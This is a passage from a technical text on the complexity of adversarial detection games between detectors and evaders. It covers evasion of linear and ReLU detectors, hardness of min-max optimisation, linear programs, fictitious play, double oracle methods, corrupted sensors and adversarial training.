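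If only the number of 1s matters, the table shrinks to 21 × 21 = 441 entries, and 99 of them are within the two-flip budget. For independent symbols, this simplification doesn't weaken the detector's guarantee. If the detector shuffles each sequence before applying a rule that uses the order, the result depends only on the number of 1s. Shuffling doesn't raise the worst-case error, because it only averages over attacks that the budget already allows.

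An evader who knows the detector's rule needs only the table row for the sequence it has received. With 20 symbols and up to two flips, it can try all 211 replacements and send one that raises no alarm. With 1,000 symbols and up to 100 flips, there are about 10¹⁴⁰ replacements. Whether the evader can find a good one without trying them all depends on the structure of the detector's rule.

### Finding the best way past a known detector

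The easiest rule to evade is a linear one, which adds up weighted features and raises the alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose the evader may move each feature by up to δ. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) points out that the evader can find its best move in a single pass. It lowers every feature with a positive weight and raises every feature with a negative weight, each by δ. With 1,000 features there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of up and down, but the evader only has to make 1,000 separate decisions.

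The decisions are no longer separate if the detector's score includes products of features. Suppose the score rises by xᵢxⱼ for certain linked pairs, where xᵢ is how far the evader moves feature i, between −1 and 1. The evader wants to move the two features in each pair in opposite directions. If three features are all linked to one another, this is impossible, because there are only two directions. With many features, finding the best compromise is equivalent to dividing the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between the groups. This problem, called maximum cut, is NP-hard.

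Awasthi and colleagues found a way to get close to the best move for any score of degree two. Their algorithm either finds a successful evasion with a budget of Cδ√(log n), where n is the number of features and C is a constant, or proves that no evasion exists within the original budget δ. It works in two steps:

1. It replaces each feature's movement with a vector. This gives the evader more freedom than it really has, but makes the problem convex and therefore solvable. If even this freer evader cannot get past the detector, no real evader with budget δ can.
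2. Otherwise, it projects the vectors in a random direction to turn them back into numbers. The score that results is, on average, as good for the evader as the convex problem's optimum. The cost is that some features move further than δ.

A much better factor than √(log n) seems unlikely, because it would also improve on the best known approximation for a well-studied optimisation problem.

Neural networks combine linear sums with simple nonlinear units. The most common is the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has any input within given linear limits whose output also falls within given linear limits. An evader faces this problem when the input limits describe its budget and the output limits describe "no alarm".

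The proof starts from a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. The following version of the proof turns the puzzle into a detector:

1. Each feature stands for one variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The evader may set it to any number from 0 to 1.
2. For each clause, the network computes 1 − max(0, 1 − s), where s is the sum of the clause's three terms and "not C" counts as 1 − C. The result is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if all three are false.
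3. The network adds up these results. It then subtracts min(x, 1 − x) for each feature x, which ReLUs can compute. This penalises every value strictly between 0 and 1.
4. The detector raises the alarm unless the total equals the number of clauses. The evader can therefore escape only if the puzzle has a solution.

Katz and colleagues use a different term in step 3, and as printed it does not exclude values such as ½. The theorem is still correct, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) includes a proof of NP-hardness for networks in which every layer except the last consists of ReLUs.

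Later research has shown that the problem stays hard in several cases that might have been easier. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that it is hard for a network with a single hidden layer, even if each unit has only a few nonzero weights and those weights are small. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) extends this result to networks with random noise in their parameters, so the hardness does not depend on a few unusual arrangements of weights.

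If a network has no nonlinear units, the evader's problem is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. But *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) finds that, even for these networks, if the weights are known only to within a tolerance, deciding whether some weights in that range allow a failure is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. That problem is NP-hard.

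The detector's designer also faces a computationally hard problem. Awasthi and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption, no efficient algorithm can always find a robust rule of degree two from labelled examples, even when a perfect one exists. Such rules are easy to learn if they don't have to be robust.

### Solving for both players at once

Players who can compute best responses instantly may still take a very long time to find an equilibrium. In *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, Hazan and Koren (2015) study zero-sum games in which each player has N pure strategies and the payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Each player has an oracle that immediately gives a best response to any mixed strategy of the opponent. They prove that no algorithm can reliably get within ¼ of the game's value in far fewer than √N steps. Without the oracles, the number of steps is roughly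 proportional to N.

The oracles therefore help a lot, but not enough when N is very large. With 2¹⁰⁰ strategies, √N is still about 10¹⁵. The proof constructs a game in which each best response reveals only a slightly better strategy, so the players can improve only in small steps. David Aldous had shown in 1983 that searching for a function's lowest point this way can take a very large number of steps. Hazan and Koren also give an algorithm that matches their limit, and note that with extra structure, such as linear or convex losses, the time often grows only as a power of log N.

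Another approach is to describe each strategy by a few continuous parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and adjust both players' parameters in small steps. This avoids the long list of strategies, but the payoff is usually no longer convex in the minimiser's parameters or concave in the maximiser's, so an equilibrium in pure strategies may not exist. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, give the example (x − y)², where the minimiser picks x and the maximiser picks y, both between 0 and 1. The maximiser moves y to the endpoint farther from x, the minimiser then moves x to match y, and one of them can always do better by moving again. They prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game of this kind has even an approximate equilibrium in pure strategies.

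Randomising solves the problem in this example. If y is 0 or 1 with equal probability and x is ½, neither player can gain by deviating, and the value of the game is ¼. But a mixed strategy over a network's weights is a far larger object than one set of weights, so size is a problem again.

Many researchers therefore look for a local equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve much by a small change. For smooth payoffs, one always exists if "much" and "small" are suitably defined. Because existence is guaranteed, the right measure of difficulty is the complexity class PPAD, not NP-hardness. In a typical PPAD problem, each point in an enormous network has at most one predecessor and one successor, so the points form paths. Given one end of a path, another end must exist, but finding it may mean following the path for an exponential number of steps. Computing an equilibrium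 of a general two-player game that is not zero-sum is among the hardest problems in PPAD.

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding a local equilibrium is equally hard, but their proof requires each player's permitted moves to depend on the other's choice. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows how much this dependence adds to the difficulty, since it makes the problem PPAD-hard even when the payoff is bilinear. In most detection games, the evader's budget does not depend on the detector's rule. A cap on false alarms could link the two players' permitted moves if the evader alters normal signals, but Tondi and colleagues avoid this by requiring the rule to meet the cap under the worst attack.

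The case of independent constraints remained open until Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved, in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, that it is PPAD-hard too, even if each variable ranges from 0 to 1. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, then proved a limit that needs no assumption about PPAD. An algorithm that can only query the payoff and its gradient at chosen points needs a number of queries exponential in the number of variables, even with unlimited computation between queries.

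Minimising a smooth function is much easier. An algorithm can find a point where small steps no longer help using a number of queries proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error. Each step lowers the function, so the search cannot cycle. With two players, each step that helps one may hurt the other, and the search can cycle forever.

*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) shows that the hardness persists even if the payoff is just a sum of products of two variables and each variable appears in at most three terms. This has a consequence for zero-sum games between two teams, where teammates share one payoff but must each randomise on their own. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that finding an approximate equilibrium in these games is PPAD-complete even with only two players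 on each side. A game between two smugglers and two inspectors may therefore be hard to solve if partners cannot coordinate their random choices, although it would be an ordinary two-player game if they could.

### Games that unfold over time

When players move continuously, the natural object to compute is a function V(x, t), the value of the rest of the game if the system is in state x at time t. Over a short interval h, the players incur some cost and move to a new state, so

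V(x, t) = min over a of max over d of [c·h + V(x + f·h, t + h)]

where a and d are the players' actions, c is the rate of cost and f is the velocity of the state. Both c and f may depend on the actions. As h shrinks to zero, this becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation:

−∂V/∂t = min over a of max over d of [c + ∇V · f]

A solution would give both players' best actions in every situation, but it is usually hard to compute. If each coordinate of the state takes 100 values, a table of V needs 10⁴ entries for two coordinates and 10²⁴ for twelve.

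Kim, Pant and colleagues (2026), in *A Surveillance Evasion Game with Continuous Sensor Redeployment via Bilevel Optimization*, decided not to solve this equation for a drone trying to slip past ten sensors. The defender can place each sensor anywhere along the edge of a building. Five of the sensors sweep from side to side, and the drone tries to pass while they face the other way. Kim and colleagues give three reasons:

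- The sweeping sensors make V discontinuous, because a tiny delay can turn a safe crossing into a detection.
- Both players choose from continuous sets, which leads to an equation in many dimensions with no closed-form solution.
- The formulas for visibility and for the overall chance of detection make each player's own problem non-convex. Simplifying them would misrepresent how the sensors work.

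The researchers alternate between improving the drone's route and improving the sensors' positions until small changes help neither side. In 500 simulated cases, the average probability of detection was 10% with the sensors placed at random and 42% after optimisation. The method converged in 96.8% of the cases. In one case, the route and sensor positions kept cycling until the researchers restarted the search from a new random placement.

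These figures do not guarantee a detection rate. At a local equilibrium, the drone gains nothing by changing its route slightly, but a completely different route might be much safer. Kim and colleagues also write the game's value as if the drone committed first, although the defender places its sensors first. Without a saddle point, the detection rate the defender can guarantee may be lower than that value.

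The defender could still compute the drone's best response to a single sensor placement. The logarithm of the drone's chance of staying undetected adds up along its route, so finding the safest route is a shortest-path problem. This is feasible on a grid with 100 × 100 positions and 100 moments in time, which has only a million combinations of place and time. Computing the equilibrium is still infeasible because it also requires a search over ten sensor positions.

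### Structures that keep a game solvable

| Structure | Why it helps | Where it stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| Convex strategy sets with a convex–concave payoff | A local equilibrium is also a global one | Strategies described by the weights of neural networks |
| A least favourable pair | One likelihood ratio serves every threshold and sample size | Budgets such as relative entropy, where the worst distribution depends on the alarm region |
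| Symmetry | Strategies that differ only in the order of symbols merge into one | Signals in which order carries information, such as photographs |
| Low dimension | A computer can search the whole space | Signals with more than a handful of features |

If the players choose probabilities directly, every detection game with finitely many observations has a payoff that is convex in one player's choices and concave in the other's. The only difficulty is then the number of probabilities. Describing strategies with fewer parameters reduces that number but usually destroys convexity. If the payoff stays concave for one player, an algorithm can still find a local solution to within a tolerance ε, using a number of queries polynomial in the number of variables and 1/ε.

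The evader's best strategy against a neural network is easier to compute when there are few features. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions, and the number of regions can grow quickly with the number of features. With two features and one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs, 100 lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, and the evader can solve a linear program in each. With ten features, there may be about 2 × 10¹³ regions.

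Some hardness remains even when each player controls only one variable. For such games, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) prove in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that a deterministic algorithm needs a number of queries at least proportional to 1/√ε, where ε is the permitted error. Reducing the permitted error a hundredfold therefore increases this minimum tenfold. This matters to someone who wants fifty correct digits, but a detector's designer rarely needs more than three or four, and a grid over the two variables is enough for that.

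A designer can also build convexity into the detector. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* suggests architectures such as input-convex networks, whose score is a convex function of the signal. When an evader tries to lower such a score, every local minimum is also a global minimum, so the designer can compute the worst case exactly. This works only for missed detections, because an evader who wants to cause false alarms has to maximise the convex score, and the maximum may lie at any of the 2ⁿ corners of its budget, where n is the number of features.

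### What hardness means for the detector's guarantee

The guarantee of the detector's equilibrium rule does not depend on the evader's computing power. If the evader cannot find its best strategy, the actual error may be lower than the value of the game. Predictions of the evader's behavior are less reliable, because an evader that cannot compute its equilibrium strategy may do something quite different.

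However, computational hardness also affects the detector's designer, who has to find a rule and work out how badly it can fail. Simulated attacks give only a lower bound on the rule's worst-case error. For example, a designer who tested a detector only with the random attack of Tondi and colleagues on a sequence of 1,000 symbols could think it nearly perfect, even though a better-informed evader would always escape it.

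Convex relaxations overestimate the evader, because they give it more freedom than it has. If the relaxed evader fails, the detector is safe, but if it succeeds, a real evader might still fail. The algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues leaves a similar uncertainty, because when it finds an evasion that needs several times the budget δ, the designer still does not know whether one exists within δ.

The evader also has an easier task than the designer. It only has to find one signal that the detector misses, and it can test candidates on a copy of the detector. The designer has to show that no such signal exists, which for a ReLU network may mean ruling out every combination of active and inactive units.

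A designer should not rely on hardness to stop the evader either. NP-hardness means that no efficient method works on every detector, unless every problem in NP has one, but a particular detector may still be easy to fool. An evader also often needs only an adequate strategy rather than the best one. Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, so there were up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive units. The method could ignore most of these, and they used it to prove several safety properties, including that small perturbations of certain inputs would not change the advice given to the aircraft.

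## Approximating the equilibrium with finite games and linear programs

When a game is too hard to solve exactly, a computer may be able to solve a smaller, finite version of it. If each player has a manageable number of options, the equilibrium can be found with a linear program, which minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints. The remaining difficulties are choosing a finite game that is close to the real one and measuring how far off its solution is.

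### The detector's program and the evader's

The upload game had a simple solution because the detector saw exactly how much the evader took. Suppose the detector now sees only the total of the evader's upload and a legitimate user's. The user uploads 0, 1 or 2 gigabytes in an hour, with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. The evader adds 1 or 2 gigabytes and gains that amount if there is no alarm. The cap on false alarms is 10%.

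Let p(o) be the probability of the total o when there is no evader, P(o|a) its probability when the evader takes action a, and R(a) the gain from that action. Petrova and colleagues write the detector's problem as a linear program whose unknowns are V and the alarm probabilities φ(o):

minimise V, subject to

R(a) Σ P(o|a)(1 − φ(o)) ≤ V for every action a

Σ p(o)φ(o) ≤ 0.1

0 ≤ φ(o) ≤ 1 for every total o

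The first constraint makes V at least as large as the evader's best expected gain, so minimising V gives the detector the rule with the best worst case.

| Total upload | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with no evader | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Probability if the evader adds 1 | 0% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Probability if the evader adds 2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
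| Best alarm probability | 0% | 6.25% | 43.75% | 100% | 100% |

Alarms at totals of 3 and 4 are never false, because no user reaches those totals alone. The detector divides its false alarms between totals of 1 and 2 so that the evader gains 0.675 from either action. If it used them all on totals of 2, the evader would add 1 and gain 0.7.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program built from the same numbers. Here the dual gives the evader's strategy. Suppose the evader takes action a with probability w(a), and let S(o) = Σ w(a)R(a)P(o|a) be the part of its average gain that comes from the total o when there are no alarms. A rule φ removes Σ φ(o)S(o) of this gain. For any price λ ≥ 0 on false alarms, a rule within the cap satisfies

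Σ φ(o)S(o) ≤ 0.1λ + Σ φ(o)(S(o) − λp(o)) ≤ 0.1λ + Σ max(0, S(o) − λp(o))

The evader therefore gains at least Σ S(o) minus the right-hand side, whatever the detector does. The dual program chooses w and λ to maximize this guaranteed gain. Its optimal value equals that of the detector's program, and most solvers return both solutions together.

In the example, the evader adds 1 gigabyte 75% of the time and 2 gigabytes 25% of the time, and λ is 2.25. Without alarms, it would gain 1.25 on average. The free alarms at 3 and 4 remove 0.35 and the capped ones remove 0.225, which leaves 0.675. At totals of 1 and 2, S(o)/p(o) equals λ, so the detector is indifferent between them and can randomise. A designer can also use λ to calculate the effect of changing the cap. Raising it from 10% to 11% would lower the evader's gain by 0.0225.

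### Bounds from both sides

Even strategies that are not optimal bound the value. The evader's best gain against a given permitted rule is an upper bound, since the detector can use that rule to guarantee that the evader gains no more. The evader's lowest gain from a given strategy, across all permitted rules, is a lower bound.

For example, suppose a designer guesses that the detector should use its whole cap on totals of 2, and that the evader should choose its two actions equally often. The evader can gain at most 0.7 against the first guess, and the second guarantees it at least 0.65 against any rule the detector uses. So without solving the game, the designer knows that its value is between 0.65 and 0.7, and that neither guess has an exploitability above 0.05.

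This check works no matter how the designer found the two strategies, but the best responses must be exact. If a search for the evader's best response misses it, the result is too low to serve as an upper bound.

### Cutting a continuous signal into cells

A linear program needs a finite list of signals, so a designer must divide a continuous signal into cells. To see how much error this causes, suppose the detector sees the evader's upload directly, as in the original upload game. Normal users are equally likely to upload any amount from 0 to 1 gigabyte, the evader gains what it uploads, and the false-alarm rate is again capped at 10%. If the game's value is V, the earlier formula for the alarm probability gives a false-alarm rate of 1 − V + V ln V. Setting this rate to 10% gives the exact value, V = 0.5875.

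With ten equal cells, the designer can credit the evader with either the largest or the smallest gain in each cell. Using the largest gains gives a value of 0.626, which is an upper bound because the evader can't gain more anywhere else in the cell. Using the smallest gains gives 0.550, which is a lower bound because the evader can guarantee at least this much by spreading its uploads evenly within each cell, as normal users do. The detector then can't catch it more often by treating parts of a cell differently. With 100 cells, the bounds narrow to 0.584 and 0.591.

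When the detector sees only a total, the error is harder to bound. Petrova and colleagues assume that the evader takes the most rewarding action in each cell. But a slightly smaller upload, though it earns less reward, changes the distribution of totals and may trigger fewer alarms. The value of their finite game therefore approximates the true value but is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on it.

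The number of cells is a bigger obstacle. Six features with ten steps each give a million cells. If any evader action can lead to any observation, the program needs a million times a million probabilities, or about 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each. Petrova and colleagues had to make their grid coarser as they added features, using 1,000 steps for one feature, 12 per feature for three features, and 4 per feature for five. The time needed to solve a linear program grows only polynomially with the program's size, but that size grows exponentially with the number of features.

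A fine grid also needs a lot of data. With 20,000 records of normal behaviour and a million cells, at least 98% of the cells are empty. Alarms in empty cells add nothing to the false-alarm rate that the program calculates, so it always raises them there, and new normal data that fall into those cells can push the actual rate over the cap. Petrova and colleagues reduce this problem by smoothing the records into a continuous density before they compute the probability of each cell. However, smoothing can overestimate the probability of some cells under normal behaviour, and the detector then raises fewer alarms there.

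### Fictitious play

Players can also approach an equilibrium without solving a linear program, by playing the game repeatedly. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player assumes that the other will keep choosing its strategies in the same proportions as it has so far, and plays a best response to that mix.

Suppose a detector has three rules, all within its cap on false alarms, and the evader has three attacks. The table gives the probability that the evader escapes.

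| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Rule B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Rule C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The players start with rule A and attack 1. The evader's best response to A is attack 2, which it uses for the next five rounds. The detector stays with A for two more rounds and then switches to B. After ten rounds, if the players break ties in favour of the earlier option, the detector has used A three times and B seven times, and the evader has used attack 1 three times, attack 2 five times and attack 3 twice.

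The two-sided check shows how close these averages are to an equilibrium. Attack 1 escapes the detector's average strategy with probability 0.45, and rule B holds the evader's average strategy to 0.31, so the value is between 0.31 and 0.45. The detector has not yet used C, although it must use C one time in seven at the equilibrium.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average strategies approach an equilibrium in every finite zero-sum game. The theorem does not apply to the strategy a player uses in any single round. If a detector deployed only its latest rule, it would be playing a pure strategy, and an evader who knew the rule could exploit it.

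In games that are not zero-sum, fictitious play may cycle forever. Hespanha and Garagić, in *Sensor-Reveal Games*, study one in which it converges. A fishing boat decides whether to fish illegally and whether to switch off the transmitter that broadcasts its position. Switching it off hides the boat's path, but makes a collision more dangerous and looks suspicious. For any given choice about the transmitter, the boat has only two options, to fish illegally or not. This guarantees that fictitious play converges, provided each pure strategy of one player has a unique best response from the other.

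In their simulation, the boat always fished illegally for the first 100,000 rounds, and the detector learned to raise the alarm every time. The boat then began to use fictitious play too, and both players approached the equilibrium. According to Hespanha and Garagić's formulas, at equilibrium the boat fishes illegally 25% of the time, and the detector follows its sensor 85% of the time and otherwise reports "normal" whatever the sensor shows.

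The detector, here a coastguard, does not need to know what the boat gains from illegal fishing, because it responds only to how often the boat has done it. But it does need to learn about the illegal trips it missed, or it would underestimate how often boats break the law.

### The double oracle method

Fictitious play uses the whole list of strategies. The double oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, starts with a few strategies and adds others only when they turn out to be useful. Each round has three steps:

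1. Solve the small game in which the players may use only the strategies found so far.
2. Find each player's best response in the full game to the other's equilibrium strategy in the small game.
3. Add any best response that is new. If neither player has a new one, stop.

The best responses in step 2 also give the bounds on the value. Starting again from rule A and attack 1, the method runs as follows.

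| Round | Rules | Attacks | Value of the small game | Lower bound | Upper bound | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | Attack 2 |
| 2 | A | 1, 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | Rule B |
| 3 | A, B | 1, 2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.40 | Attack 3 |
| 4 | A, B | 1, 2, 3 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Rule C |
| 5 | A, B, C | 1, 2, 3 | 0.371 | 0.371 | 0.371 | Nothing |

In round 3, both players choose their two strategies equally often, and the evader escapes with probability 0.35. Rule C would do worse against attacks 1 and 2, so the detector adds no rule. But attack 3 escapes with probability 0.40 against both A and B. The value of the full game is therefore between 0.35 and 0.40. A designer who is satisfied with that accuracy can stop here and use A and B equally often.

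In round 4, the evader uses only attack 3, and rule C cuts its chance of escape to 0.20. This lower bound is worse than the one from round 3, so it is best to keep the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound found so far. In round 5, the detector uses A, B and C with probabilities 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7, and the evader uses its attacks with probabilities 2/7, 2/7 and 3/7. The value is 13/35, or about 0.371.

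In a finite game, the method always terminates, because each round either adds a strategy or stops. When it stops, neither player has a better option in the full game, so the solution of the small game is an equilibrium of the full one. In the worst case, as here, it needs every strategy. Hazan and Koren's theorem also implies that some games require a very large number of rounds, even if finding each best response takes no time.

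In a detection game, the detector's search is usually easy, because its best response to a given mixture of attacks is a likelihood-ratio test with the threshold set by the cap. The evader's search can be NP-hard, and if it misses the best attack, the method may stop too early and report an overly optimistic bound.

### Double oracle without a grid

The method can also add strategies from a continuous range, so it needs no grid. Kasl (2020), in *Strategic Games in Adversarial Classification Problems*, tried this on the Yasodharan and Loiseau game in which the evader chooses a share of 1s from 70% to 90% and incurs a penalty equal to that share's distance from 80%. With 150 observations, each error rate is a sum of at most 151 terms, one for each possible number of 1s.

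Kasl ran the method 100 times from random starting points for each of several sequence lengths. It usually finished in fewer than five rounds and almost always in fewer than 15. With 150 observations, the evader settled on 80% 1s and the detector on a threshold just above 99. That pair is not quite an equilibrium, because an evader who switched to 70% would escape about 16% of the time, which outweighs the penalty of 0.1.

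With continuous strategies, the algorithm also needs a rule for when two strategies count as the same. Otherwise it may keep adding strategies that are almost identical. When Kasl rounded the evader's share to two decimals and the threshold to a whole number, the computation took 17 seconds. With 14 decimals for both, it took 239 seconds, and the threshold changed only from 99 to 99.375.

Kasl noted that nobody had proved that the method converges in infinite games. In 2021, he and three colleagues proved that it converges if both strategy sets are compact and the payoff is continuous, and that it reaches any chosen accuracy in finitely many rounds. His test game meets these conditions. The evader's shares form a closed interval, and only finitely many of the detector's thresholds produce different rules.

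The theorem assumes exact best responses, and one of Kasl's variations shows what can happen without them. He let the detector choose a smooth, two-parameter curve for its alarm probability. The search settled on a curve that almost never raises the alarm when there are 100 ones. The best rule does raise it there, because that count is about 3.3 times as likely with the evader as without. The two error rates add up to about 0.011% instead of 0.007%, which is a tiny absolute loss but about 60% more errors.

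### Corrupted sensors

Symmetry can shrink a finite game enough to solve it exactly. Suppose three sensors each report whether an intruder is present, and each is wrong 10% of the time. An intruder is present half the time. An attacker controls one sensor and knows whether an intruder is present, but does not see the other two reports. The detector does not know which sensor the attacker controls.

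There are eight possible combinations of reports, so the detector has 2⁸ = 256 deterministic rules. In *Adversarial detection as a zero-sum game*, Vamvoudakis, Hespanha and colleagues (2012) use the symmetry between the sensors to reduce this number. Because the sensors are equally reliable, the detector only needs to count how many report an intruder, which leaves four possible counts and 2⁴ = 16 rules. In *Sensor Manipulation Games in Cyber Security*, Hespanha then shows that under certain conditions each player needs only two strategies. The table gives the resulting error rates for this example.

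| | The controlled sensor lies | The controlled sensor tells the truth |
|---|---|---|
| The detector follows the majority | 19% | 1% |
| The detector follows the majority but overrules unanimous reports | 18% | 82% |

If the controlled sensor always lies, the three sensors agree only when both of the others are wrong, so the detector should overrule a unanimous report. To stop the detector from exploiting this, the attacker tells the truth about 1.2% of the time, which makes a unanimous report equally likely to be right or wrong. The detector overrules unanimous reports 22% of the time, and the value of the game is 18.8%.

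The detector gains only 0.2 percentage points by doing this instead of always following the majority. By Hespanha's formula, it should overrule unanimous reports only if the probability that an attacker controls one of the sensors is at least 98.6%. Below that, it should always follow the majority, so it does not need a precise estimate of this probability.

The attack itself does far more damage. With three honest sensors, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Hespanha shows that when sensor errors are rare, the error rate of a detector with N sensors, M of them corrupted, scales as the sensors' own error rate raised to the power (N + 1 − 2M)/2. Each corrupted sensor is therefore useless and also cancels out an honest one.

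The exact solution holds only while the number of sensors is below roughly 2 divided by their error rate, a limit of 20 in this example. For larger numbers, Vamvoudakis, Hespanha and colleagues (2014) give a simpler detector that compares the count with a threshold. Its error can exceed the minimum, but the difference is small when there are many sensors. In Hespanha's version of the result, the difference shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of honest sensors.

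Vamvoudakis and colleagues note that solving the matrix game directly is feasible only for a few sensors. Each row of the matrix is a deterministic rule, so N sensors give 2^(N+1) rows even after the reduction by symmetry. A linear program like the one for the upload game needs only one alarm probability for each count. With 20 sensors, four of them corrupted, that means 21 probabilities instead of about two million rules. If all the sensors had different error rates, the detector could no longer rely on the count, and the program would need an alarm probability for each of about a million combinations of reports. In *Secure Detection*, Ren and Mo derive an equilibrium for sensors that differ and use it to decide which sensors to install on a limited budget.

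### When the payoffs are unknown

So far the players have known every number in the payoff table. In *Sensor Scheduling in Intrusion Detection Games with Uncertain Payoffs*, Bhargav, Sundaram and Ghasemi (2025) study a defender who may have to learn those numbers during play. The defender chooses which way to point each sensor, and the intruder chooses a path through a building. With ten sensors, each of which can point in four directions, the defender has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 pure strategies.

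The first step is to solve the game for known sensors with a method related to fictitious play. Each direction of each sensor has a weight that determines how often the defender uses that direction. After each round, the method reduces the weights of the directions that did badly against the intruder's best path. Because the payoff uses the logarithm of the probability of missing the intruder, each sensor adds its own term, and the method can update the sensors separately. Ten sensors with four directions each therefore need 40 weights instead of over a million. The defender's average strategy approaches an equilibrium.

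In the paper's tests, going from five sensors to eight raised the running time of this method from 6 to 12 seconds. The version with a weight for every joint strategy went from 12 to 365 seconds. These times show how the two methods scale, but they are hard to believe as reported. By the paper's own formula, the accuracy it reports for eight sensors needs about 22 million rounds, and completing them in 12 seconds would leave about half a microsecond for each.

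Using the logarithm also changes what the defender guarantees. If one strategy misses the intruder 9% of the time on every path, and another misses 1% of the time on half its draws and 81% on the other half, both have the same average logarithm, but the second misses 41% of intruders. A defender who cares about the number of missed intruders would need the probability itself as the payoff, and the sensors' contributions could no longer just be added together.

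When all the sensors share one unknown detection probability, the defender estimates it in each round from past successes and failures, then solves the game as if the estimate were correct. Bhargav and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the defender's total loss beyond the value of the game grows roughly like the square root of the number of rounds. The average loss per round therefore approaches the value or falls below it.

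If the sensors have different detection probabilities, the defender also has to explore, since it cannot learn about a sensor that the intruder never passes. The defender uses optimistic estimates for sensors with few observations, so it tries them until it has enough data. For ten sensors, four directions and 50 paths, the main factor in the bound on the total loss is about 50 times smaller than if the defender had to learn about every joint strategy separately.

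Both results assume that the defender learns after each round which path the intruder took, even if no sensor detected the intruder. A defender that hears only about the intruders it catches would overestimate how good its sensors are.

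## Approximating the equilibrium by training against simulated opponents

With ten or more features, a designer often has neither a usable grid nor exact best responses, and instead trains a detector against a simulated evader. Most methods use a version of the same loop:

1. Search for the evader's best response to the current detector.
2. Adjust the detector to do better against that response.
3. Repeat until neither player improves much.
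4. Keep a mixture of the detectors found along the way, or the one that did best against its own worst-case evader.

Step 4 matters because the latest detector may be no better than the earlier ones.

### Why the latest detector may be a poor choice

In the two-day customs game, suppose the inspector inspects the first day with probability ½ + x and the smuggler crosses that day with probability ½ + y. The inspector then catches the smuggler with probability ½ + 2xy, and at the equilibrium x and y are both zero. Both players learn in small steps. After each round, the inspector raises x by a tenth of y, and the smuggler lowers y by a tenth of x.

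If the inspector starts at 60% and the smuggler at 50%, the smuggler shifts towards the second day, the inspector follows, and the smuggler then shifts back towards the first. After 63 rounds the smuggler is at about 50% again, but the inspector is at 63.7%, farther from the equilibrium than at the start. Each player's average over the 63 rounds, however, is within one percentage point of 50%.

*ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) illustrates this problem with the payoff xy. Whenever one player's strategy changes sign, the second player's best response jumps to the opposite extreme, so the second player has to relearn how to respond.

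A detector that retrains completely after every attack can swing even more sharply. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* proves this for a linear detector and an evader who can alter both kinds of signal. Suppose a feature averages 0.2 in the evader's signals and −0.2 in normal ones, and the evader can shift it by 0.5. The cycle runs as follows:

- A detector trained on unaltered signals treats high values as suspicious.
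- The evader lowers its own signals to an average of −0.3 and raises normal ones to 0.3, so the retrained detector treats low values as suspicious.
- The evader shifts both kinds the other way, to averages of 0.7 and −0.7, and the detector returns to its original rule.

The same thing happens with every feature whose average is smaller than the evader's budget. The paper gives conditions under which a detector with many such features never settles. At the equilibrium, the detector ignores these features.

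### Exploitability descent

The cycles disappear if the evader's response is always up to date and the detector changes only a little at a time. *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues, 2019) presents a method based on this idea. Each round starts by computing an exact best response to each player's strategy, as in fictitious play. Each player then adjusts its strategy slightly to do better against that response.

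In the customs game, suppose the inspector checks the first day with 60% probability. The smuggler then always crosses on the second day, so the inspector lowers that probability. Once it falls below 50%, the smuggler switches to the first day and the inspector raises it again. If the steps shrink over time, the inspector settles at 50%. In the earlier version, the smuggler also moved in small steps, so its response lagged and both players' probabilities kept cycling.

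For strategies stored as tables of probabilities, Lockhart and colleagues prove that a version of the method produces at least one strategy close to an equilibrium strategy. That strategy is easy to identify because the method has already computed the best response to each one it produced. The proof does not cover neural networks, but in two of the four small card and dice games tested, networks came closer to equilibrium than tables did after the same number of rounds.

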